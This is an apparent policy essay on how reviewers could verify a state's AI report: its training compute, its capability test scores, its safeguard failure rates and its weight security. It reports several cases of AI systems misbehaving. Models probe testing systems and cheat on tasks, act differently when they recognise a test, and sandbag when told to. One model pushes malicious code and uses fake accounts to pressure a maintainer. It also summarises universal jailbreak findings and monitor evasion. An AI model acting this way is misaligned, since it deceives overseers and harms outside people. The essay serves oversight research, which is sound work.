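| Repeating parts of a run | Research; needs a trusted data centre | Baker and colleagues (July 2025) |
| Network monitors and power sensors | Research; suitable devices and ways to analyse their data still needed | Baker and colleagues (July 2025) |

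The two years that Scher and Thiergart allowed for the added processor have now passed. Lucid Computing's trial of verification equipment on a few racks of H100 servers is a start, but it is still far from a device that two rival governments would trust on 65,000 chips. A review in 2027 would have to rely mainly on the first two methods in the table.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Suppose reviewers do confirm entry 1, and State A's company owns 200,000 H100s. Those chips provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours in a year, and the declared run used 140 million of them, or 8%. Even a perfect check of that run would leave the other 92% unexamined. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation would need only about 69 million chip-hours, or 4% of the year's total.

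Reviewers would therefore have to account for the rest. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish a breakdown of their computing every two weeks, along with any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. In their example, 7% of a company's computing is listed as "idle", which covers spare chips, faults and racks that have not started work. For State A's company, 7% would be 123 million chip-hours, more than enough for a hidden run above the threshold. An auditor should want evidence that the chips listed as idle were not in use, such as power readings for their racks.

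Random sampling would help reviewers find jobs that the company had recorded under a false label. Dean and Larsen want each published breakdown to describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, sampled so that larger projects are more likely to be picked. If reviewers drew 30 jobs from the company's whole log in the same way, a mislabelled run that used 4% of the computing would be in the sample about 70% of the time. Drawing 75 jobs would raise that to about 95%. The reviewers would still have to recognise it as a training run, and sampling would never find a run that was missing from the log.

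Reviewers could look for an undeclared training run by subtracting the number of chips they had seen in declared data centres from the number chip makers had delivered to the country, then asking where the rest had gone. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few firms make the chips, while a developer may be able to spread one training run across several smaller sites. They say inspectors could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in.

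The count would have to be very accurate. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip maker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a family of AI chips developed with Google. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their combined computing power at that of 2 million H100s. A run like State A's needs 65,000 H100s, so if the count missed just over 3% of that one quarter's shipments, the missing chips would be enough for another such run.

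Reviewers would also have to look beyond the famous AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that adding the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Cloud companies control much of the remainder. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring them to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing, as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering.

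Reporting rules for data centres can leave gaps too. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. State A's 65,000 chips have a combined peak of 6.5 × 10¹⁹, so the cluster behind its declared run would have fallen below that limit. States that want to find runs above 10²⁶ operations should work out the smallest number of chips that could finish one in a year, and set the reporting limit below a cluster of that size.

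### Satellites, intelligence and insiders

Satellite images can reveal large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that are missing from a state's list of data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. They also would not help much with a run at a declared site, where State A's 91 megawatts would be only 9% of a one-gigawatt data centre's power. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

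Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and track chip shipments without the other state's permission. But other governments cannot easily check what an agency finds, and may suspect it of inventing the findings. The review team could use such tips as the IAEA used satellite pictures of North Korea, which gave it a reason to ask for access to two sites. The team should then base its report on its own evidence.

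Engineers, data-centre technicians and staff at a cloud company might know about an undeclared run. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports, and note that an EU directive already protects people who report breaches of EU law. A national law would protect someone less if their own government had filed the false report. An international agreement would need a channel that the government did not control, and perhaps an offer of residence abroad. Interviews with randomly chosen staff would also help, because an employee who is afraid to come forward may still give an answer that does not fit the official account.

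### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss most models like Anthropic's. State A could lower it to the EU's 10²⁵, which would bring more of the important models into the report but make it much harder to confirm that the list was complete. A 10²⁵ run needs only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or 0.4% of the yearly chip-hours in the example above. Even Dean and Larsen's best case, an error of about 6%, could hide 15 such runs.

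Users in backslashN's forum thread disagreed about how serious this is. BackslashN was thinking of a proposal called Plan A, under which companies would share better training methods openly because monitors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. The plan looks unsafe if smaller clusters are enough, and another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed. Nesov replied that the seriousness depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But even by Nesov's account, the margin is shrinking. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods then became three times as efficient, a developer could match it with 10²⁶.

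Developers can also improve a model through later training that costs much less than the first stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that such gains could make compute thresholds ineffective. They would use a threshold only to select the 10 or 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and would keep adjusting it.

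Anthropic wants limits that draw on several measurements, including tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring. States could still ask for the amount of training compute, because it is known early and leaves records outside the company. But they should also require an entry for any model that does well on an agreed test of dangerous abilities, however little compute it took.

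## Checking claims about what a model can do

In entry 3 of its report, State A declares that its model solves 12% of the 1,000 tasks in an agreed test of dangerous capability. Reviewers can check this more directly than the claims about training, because they can test the model themselves. They have a good chance of exposing a false score, but they cannot prove that the model is incapable of the tasks it failed.

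### Repeating part of the test

The reviewers could work with the testing body that holds the tasks, as follows:

1. They confirm that State A has supplied the model it declared.
2. They agree with State A on the tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each task and the computing it may spend.
3. They draw 200 of the 1,000 tasks at random.
4. They run the tasks and read some of the model's work, to make sure it really solved what the scoring program counted as solved.
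5. They compare the score with the declared 12%.

Suppose the model solves 28 of the 200 tasks, or 14%. Another 200 tasks would have given a slightly different score, so the reviewers need to know how much the score could vary by chance. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 5 percentage points. A slightly more accurate formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true score 95% of the time.

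| Tasks solved out of 200 | Score | 95% interval | Consistent with 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% | No, too low |
| 28 | 14% | 10% to 20% | Yes |
| 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% | No, too high |

If the true score is 12%, the model should solve about 24 of the 200 tasks, and the chance that it solves 40 or more is below 1 in 1,000. A score of 5% should also worry reviewers, because State A may have supplied a weaker model or the reviewers' equipment may be faulty.

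A sample of 200 tasks is too small to catch a moderate lie reliably. If the true score were 18%, 1.5 times what State A declared, the reviewers would find a contradiction only about two times in three. Running all 1,000 tasks would catch the lie almost every time, but would take five times as much computing and expose every task to a possible leak.

Some honest states will also fail, because a 95% interval misses the true score about one time in 20. The reviewers should therefore draw a second sample before accusing anyone, since an honest state would fail both tests only about one time in 400.

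A model's total score can hide strong ability in one subject. If 200 of the 1,000 tasks concern software attacks, a model that solves 60% of those and none of the others scores 12% overall. Reviewers should therefore see the score for each subject, even if State A publishes only the total.

Reviewers also need to read the transcripts because models cheat. AISI once ran a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model tried to reach AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, since its detection program may miss some.

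### How honest testers get different scores

In autumn 2024, government testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same tests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's testers first measured a score of 89.9% and the American testers 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams shared their code and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and let it reason for different lengths of time. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

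On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. Neither team had made a mistake, but the Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer on their instructions. A nine-point difference would turn State A's 12% into 21%, and reviewers who had not agreed on a method beforehand might wrongly conclude that State A had lied.

The network has ten members, not including China, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It set out common methods in *Best Practice* (2026). Testers should run each task several times, keep complete logs and report a margin of error. They should improve their instructions to the model on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, because otherwise they may just fit the instructions to those particular tasks. The network suggests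 keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point, which would be 200 to 300 tasks in State A's test.

This guidance mostly covers questions that a program can mark, and leaves the problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an earlier joint exercise in which the network tried agent tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. AISI's list of participants includes every current member of the network except the United States.

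### Making sure it is the right model

State A could keep its score low by supplying a weaker model. *Summary*, the research institute MIRI's short account of Scher and Thiergart's paper, suggests that the sealed computing environments described earlier could help expose this.

With such a system, reviewers would check that the fingerprints of three files match: the model under test, the last saved stage of the training run in entry 1, and the model the company's customers use.

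A model that refuses a dangerous task fails the test, so a low score may show only that its safeguards work. For entry 3, the reviewers should test a version that does not refuse, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. If the company trained the model to refuse, the version without refusals will have different weights and a different fingerprint. The reviewers would then need the records of the short training run that turned one version into the other, and might have to repeat it.

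The same weights can also perform differently on different computers. Some cloud companies store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once. The network's guidance recommends running a small trial before the main test, and investigating if the results are far from the developer's own.

Several differences between two tests of a model can add up to a large gap in scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the version released the following April. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power. A reviewer who saw only the two percentages could not have known whether differences like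 these explained the gap or OpenAI's claim was false.

### Why a score is only a minimum

If the model solves 28 tasks without cheating, it can do at least that much. Its 172 failures are weaker evidence of what it can't do, because better instructions, more time or another attempt might have turned some of them into successes.

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The nine-point gap on the reading test came from elicitation alone. Giving a model more attempts also improves its results. A model that has a 40% chance of solving a task within ten attempts, as in the earlier example, has a 92% chance within fifty. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack has worked may try thousands of times.

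State A's company wants a low score on this test, so it has little reason to try hard to get the model to solve the tasks. Reviewers should try to get the model's best performance themselves, or pay independent teams for every extra task they get it to solve. They could also report the score after 1, 3, 10 and 30 attempts. If the score had stopped rising by the thirtieth attempt, readers could be a little more confident that the model could not do much better. If it was still rising, the 12% would mainly reflect the limit on attempts.

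New tools can raise a model's score without any change to the model. A model that only writes text may fail a task it could solve with a program for searching code, a way to run its own attacks on a practice network, or several copies of itself working together. Reviewers can test the model with the tools that exist today, but someone may build a better one next month.

Later training is even harder to account for. After the review, State A's company could spend a week training the model on hacking exercises, and the published 12% would no longer describe the model in use. The review should name the exact version and the test date, and the company should have to request a new test after any substantial training. A model in long-term use also needs retesting as tools improve, perhaps every six months.

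MIRI considers the science of these tests immature and thinks that in 2026 models are still improving faster than testers can keep up. This is another reason to give a low score less weight than a high one.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A model that behaves differently during tests could make a review misleading even if the reviewers had the right weights and worked carefully.

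AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

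Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as a warning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the comparison managed only six-minute problems. A model that can reason this well without writing could also recognise a test without revealing it in its text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

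It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine the inside of the model and judged that test awareness had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

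In an outside experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The previous version's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

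*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of suspicion, such as the 96%, therefore does not measure how often a model changes its behaviour.

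The developer and an outside tester can agree on the results but disagree about the cause. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested and saw newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized the tests. The cause matters to a reviewer because only an improvement from better training would be likely to carry over to ordinary use.

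Most of this evidence is about how models behave, but entry 3 is about what State A's model can do. The danger there is that a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing so on their own initiative, as CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) explains. That finding is a year old and predates the models in the newer studies.

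Reviewers can reduce the problem by making their tests resemble ordinary work and by using tasks the developer has never seen. They may also need to examine the model's internal activity, which they could do on the company's machines. In one experiment the survey describes, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

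At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Reviewers of national AI reports should also be able to withhold a conclusion when they cannot honestly reach one, and governments should not treat that as a pass.

### What governments have tested before release

The British institute, AISI, has the longest public record. AISI says it studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Leading developers have voluntarily given it early access, and it has no right to a model if the developer or the developer's government objects.

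In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The White House wanted to make sure US computer systems were secure before it let partners have the models.

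By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then received Mythos 5.2 before its release. If a close ally can lose access for several weeks, an international review team that includes Chinese experts could lose it much more easily. States would therefore need to settle the right to test in the agreement.

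The United States has its own system of confidential testing under a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models pass the classified cyber threshold. The government must protect the trade secrets of developers who give it early access and guard against leaks by its own staff.

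In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would probably improve the tests, but another government would still see them as American.

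Outsiders know little about how the system works. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a public-records lawsuit, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. A government can have good reasons to hide its test tasks, but hiding the procedure as well makes the result hard to trust.

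Testing bodies may also lack independence. CAISI, the main American testing body, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A test by such a body could be sound, but a rival country would want the review team to repeat it.

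In 2026 AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings, as well as a joint statement with Germany on understanding AI risks. These arrangements spread good methods, but they help less in a dispute between rivals because the partners are already friendly.

### Dangerous tasks and secret abilities

A test of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026 AISI found that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm and that AISI has since strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

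Reviewers should therefore run such tests on secure premises, on a practice network with no outside connection. A model cut off from the internet may do worse than one with normal access, but a copy of the websites and software it needs would reduce the difference. For biology, testers could use harmless tasks that require similar skills, although a good result on these would be weaker evidence about the dangerous ones.

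The model's answers need as much protection as the questions, so a few specialists with security clearance could mark them on site and release only the counts. The team should lock the answers away rather than destroy them immediately, so that other specialists can check the marking if State A disputes the score.

A government may also want to keep its models' cyber ability secret from its rival. The rival can test any model on public sale, so secrecy matters more for models that only selected organisations may use and for those that a military has trained further. Results for individual tasks would reveal the most, because they would show which kinds of system the model could attack.

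The states could agree to confirm that a score is below a fixed limit without publishing the score. If the limit were 20% and State A's model succeeded at 28 of 200 tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval would be just under 20%, so the reviewers could confirm that the model was below the limit under the agreed conditions. They could not confirm this if the model succeeded at 40 tasks. All the states would have to use the same limit and know what it is, whereas the American threshold is classified.

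A state may still refuse any foreign test of its military models. The team could then mark those models' abilities as untested by outsiders and concentrate on biological risks, where rival governments have a stronger shared interest in keeping models from helping terrorists.

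## Checking claims about safeguards

State A says in entry 4 of its report that its model's safeguards fail on fewer than 0.1% of an agreed class of disallowed requests. For this to be true, State A's company must have built the safeguards, be running them on the model its customers use, and have made them strong enough to stop the requests. Reviewers need different evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What could still be wrong |
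|---|---|---|
| The measure exists | Design documents, interviews with the staff responsible | Nobody switched it on, or it covers the wrong system |
| It operates on the deployed system | Live settings and logs that reviewers read themselves | It runs but is easy to beat |
| It works against a determined opponent | Attacks by skilled testers | A better opponent may succeed |

### A measure that existed only on paper

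The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed show why documents and interviews are not enough. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the open internet. A reviewer who read the test descriptions or interviewed the designers would probably have concluded that the tests had no internet access. Trying to load a web page from inside the test would have exposed the mistake.

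A poor search of the logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Its staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

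Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked. Reviewers could test the search more rigorously by planting a few invented incidents in the logs and counting how many the company finds.

The models in those tests also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is normal in such tests. Entry 4 could therefore be true of the model that customers use but false of the copies that State A's company uses internally. The entry should list the copies it covers.

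Somebody has to try to beat a monitor to find out whether it works. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors on the company's AI agents with modest effort. It also reports that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes as well.

### What 3,000 requests can prove

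Suppose the reviewers draw 3,000 requests at random from the agreed class, send them to the deployed model and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this limit quickly.

But many honest states would fail this test. If State A's safeguards failed on 0.05% of requests, half the declared limit, it would have only a 22% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 requests. A test with 20,000 requests would be fairer. Up to 12 failures would still support the claim, and State A would pass about 79% of the time.

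The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 requests were 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the safeguards treated all versions of a question alike, the reviewers would have only 100 independent trials. They could then rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Reviewers also have to allow for mistakes in marking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared automated marking with human judgements of 600 replies. The program missed 23.6% of the real failures and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. With the same error rates, it would flag about 69 of 3,000 replies even if State A's safeguards had never failed, so people would have to read every flagged reply. To allow for missed failures, the reviewers would need about 3,900 clean trials.

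### Attackers search for the weak spot

Even a perfect result on random requests applies only to requests like those in the sample. An attacker who is refused will try other methods, and needs only one that works. Testers call a method of getting past safeguards a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested four models in July 2026. They combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of five subjects, from biological weapons to hacking.

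| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the expert chose, so the same safeguards looked about 26 times weaker against the expert. State A could honestly report a 0.1% failure rate on ordinary requests while its model answered three quarters of the same requests for anyone with a universal jailbreak.

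*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the $14,000 figure "is not a certificate of safety". If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the success rate for such attacks is probably below about 0.3%. But with more than 100 million possible combinations, a rate of 0.3% would still mean at least 300,000 successful attacks. Timm and colleagues also did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, or check whether the harmful answers they obtained were accurate.

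By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them was getting harder, at least for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's testers had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in either OpenAI model they tested, but given AISI's results, a skilled team may still break a model that survives a fixed set of attacks.

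Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards have improved more in some subjects than in others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, the speaker said that it took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, while AISI has often found safeguards in other subjects much easier to break. An update can strengthen one safeguard and leave others as weak as before. Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects. Reviewers should therefore test each subject separately and repeat the tests on each new version.

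They also should not assume that an advanced model is well protected. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes improvements in resistance to the effort companies put into defences. If State A's company published the model's weights, entry 4 would soon be meaningless, because anyone could easily remove the safeguards from a copy.

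Entry 4 needs a second figure besides the failure rate. The reviewers could report that two teams of experts each spent 100 hours attacking the model, that one team found a universal jailbreak, and that the jailbreak failed when retested after the company's repair. A rival would learn how strong the safeguards were without learning how to defeat them.

### What outside reviewers of risk reports have seen

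METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. The reports cover more than safeguards, including whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, but the reviews still give a good idea of what outsiders can do with confidential evidence. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord may provide more examples.

For its first review, in October 2025, METR read Anthropic's full report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a draft of the company's internal critique and samples of test data. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's judgement.

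METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but argues that Opus 4 could have reasoned towards harmful goals in ways the tests would not reveal. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic improved its report in response.

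METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version, four as intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the public safety label should also mention operational security, and that some information from one passage could safely be public. Otherwise it found the redactions reasonable and said they had little influence on its conclusions. Readers of a national AI report would benefit from the same kind of review, since they cannot judge redacted passages themselves.

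METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed about the evidence on two major points. It thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. It also found little proof of the model's limits, since Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. Anthropic privately admitted that one set of experiments was faulty and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious work unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected faults in the other experiments.

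METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the model had carried out one of the four break-ins in January. The break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that reviewers should take little comfort from an absence of known incidents.

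METR's access has since grown. When it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026, it had more direct access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

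The first result of this deeper access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which made the assessment harder for readers to check. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

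A national review would probably face the same difficulty. The more secrets the reviewers see, the more their conclusions will depend on evidence that readers cannot see, and the more the reviewers' independence will matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. States should give reviewers at least that right and should never have a veto.

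### Protecting the weights from theft

State A would find it hardest to publish evidence that its model weights are safe from theft, because a description of the defences would help a thief get past them. Outsiders cannot lawfully try to break into a data centre without permission, though anyone can test the filters on a public chatbot. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so a company that reports no thefts may have missed one.

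Reviewers can privately check a company's claim about who can read its model weights. If the policy allows 12 people to read them, for example, reviewers could check the live settings to see how many accounts have access. They could then have a team try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights.

The reviewers could also test a limit on outgoing data. State A's model takes up at least two terabytes. If the servers that hold it can send out only 20 gigabytes a day, copying it over the network would take at least 100 days. The limit would not stop someone who compressed the file or carried out a drive, so the reviewers would have to check those routes too.

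The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights, so companies can publish something on the subject. A reviewer might write: "In May, six testers with the skills of a well-funded criminal group spent three weeks trying to copy a dummy file and failed. They found four serious weaknesses, which the company had fixed by July." This describes the opponent, the effort and the result without revealing the site, the equipment or the routes the testers tried.

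Publishing the finding before the company has fixed the weaknesses could attract thieves. The states could give the company a set period, perhaps 60 days, to fix them before the reviewers report the result.

A test that simulated an attack by criminals would not show that the weights were safe from a foreign intelligence service, and some governments reading the report might have such services. State A is unlikely to let a rival's citizens attempt the break-in. Its own security-cleared auditors could attempt it instead, while international staff chose the date, supplied the dummy file and confirmed whether it had left the building. Notes on any weaknesses should stay at the site, because a collection of notes from several companies would also be worth stealing.

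### Safeguards that change overnight

An engineer can loosen a filter in minutes without changing the model's weights, so the fingerprint of the weights would still match the one the reviewers had recorded. A review that ended in March would not cover a change made in April. Companies often have to fix a newly discovered jailbreak quickly, so an agreement should require prompt notice of changes rather than permission in advance.

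Continuous checking would need a signed record of which filters were running and with what settings. Reviewers could compare this record with the version they had tested and ask about any difference. They would also need to keep testing the model through ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the reviewers could give them stricter safeguards than everyone else.

Suppose reviewers sent 100 secret requests a day and investigated whenever they saw three or more failures in a week. If the failure rate had risen from 0.1% to 1%, they would notice within a week about 97% of the time. If it had stayed at 0.1%, they would have a false alarm about twice a year. They would need new requests regularly, since the company could block the old ones without improving its safeguards.

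The reviewers would also have to confirm that the replies came from the declared model. Baker and colleagues suggest largely the same methods for this as for checking training runs, such as repeating the computation on trusted machines. Those methods are not ready, so the first review teams would have to rely on secret test requests, the company's change records and unannounced inspections of the live settings.

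## Publishing totals instead of individual figures

Statistical offices regularly publish totals made from company secrets. An office may know what every mining company in the country sold last year, but it publishes only the sales of the whole industry. An AI agreement could treat training compute or safety incidents in the same way. But a reader who knows some of the figures in a total can often work out the others.

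### How statistical offices protect a total

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors to each total. If a region has only two mining companies, each can subtract its own sales from the total and get the other's exactly. The usual minimum is therefore three, according to SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for European statisticians. British business statistics often use five, as the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) explains. Three sites with the same owner should count as one contributor, because the rule is meant to protect the owner's figure.

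Requiring a minimum number of contributors gives little protection if one is much larger than the rest. Some offices therefore use a dominance rule, which blocks a total if the largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it, such as 75% for one or 90% for two. A rule based only on the largest contributor can fail. In an example from SDCTools, two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The larger has only half, so the total passes. But the smaller can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that its rival sold at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

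SDCTools prefers the p% rule, which is designed for that kind of rival. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the office publishes X only if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the sum of all contributions except the two largest. It is also the error the second-largest contributor would make if it estimated the largest contribution by subtracting its own from the published total. The rule requires this error to be at least p% of the largest contribution. British offices typically set p between 5 and 25.

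An office that cannot publish a figure safely may merge it with others or leave it blank. One blank is rarely enough, because readers can often calculate the missing figure from the rest of the table. In another SDCTools example, an industry's published total is 56,600, and one of its three branches is blank. Subtracting the other two branches, 47,600 and 8,002, from the total gives the missing 998. The office has to leave a second branch blank, and in larger tables it may need up to three extra blanks to protect one figure.

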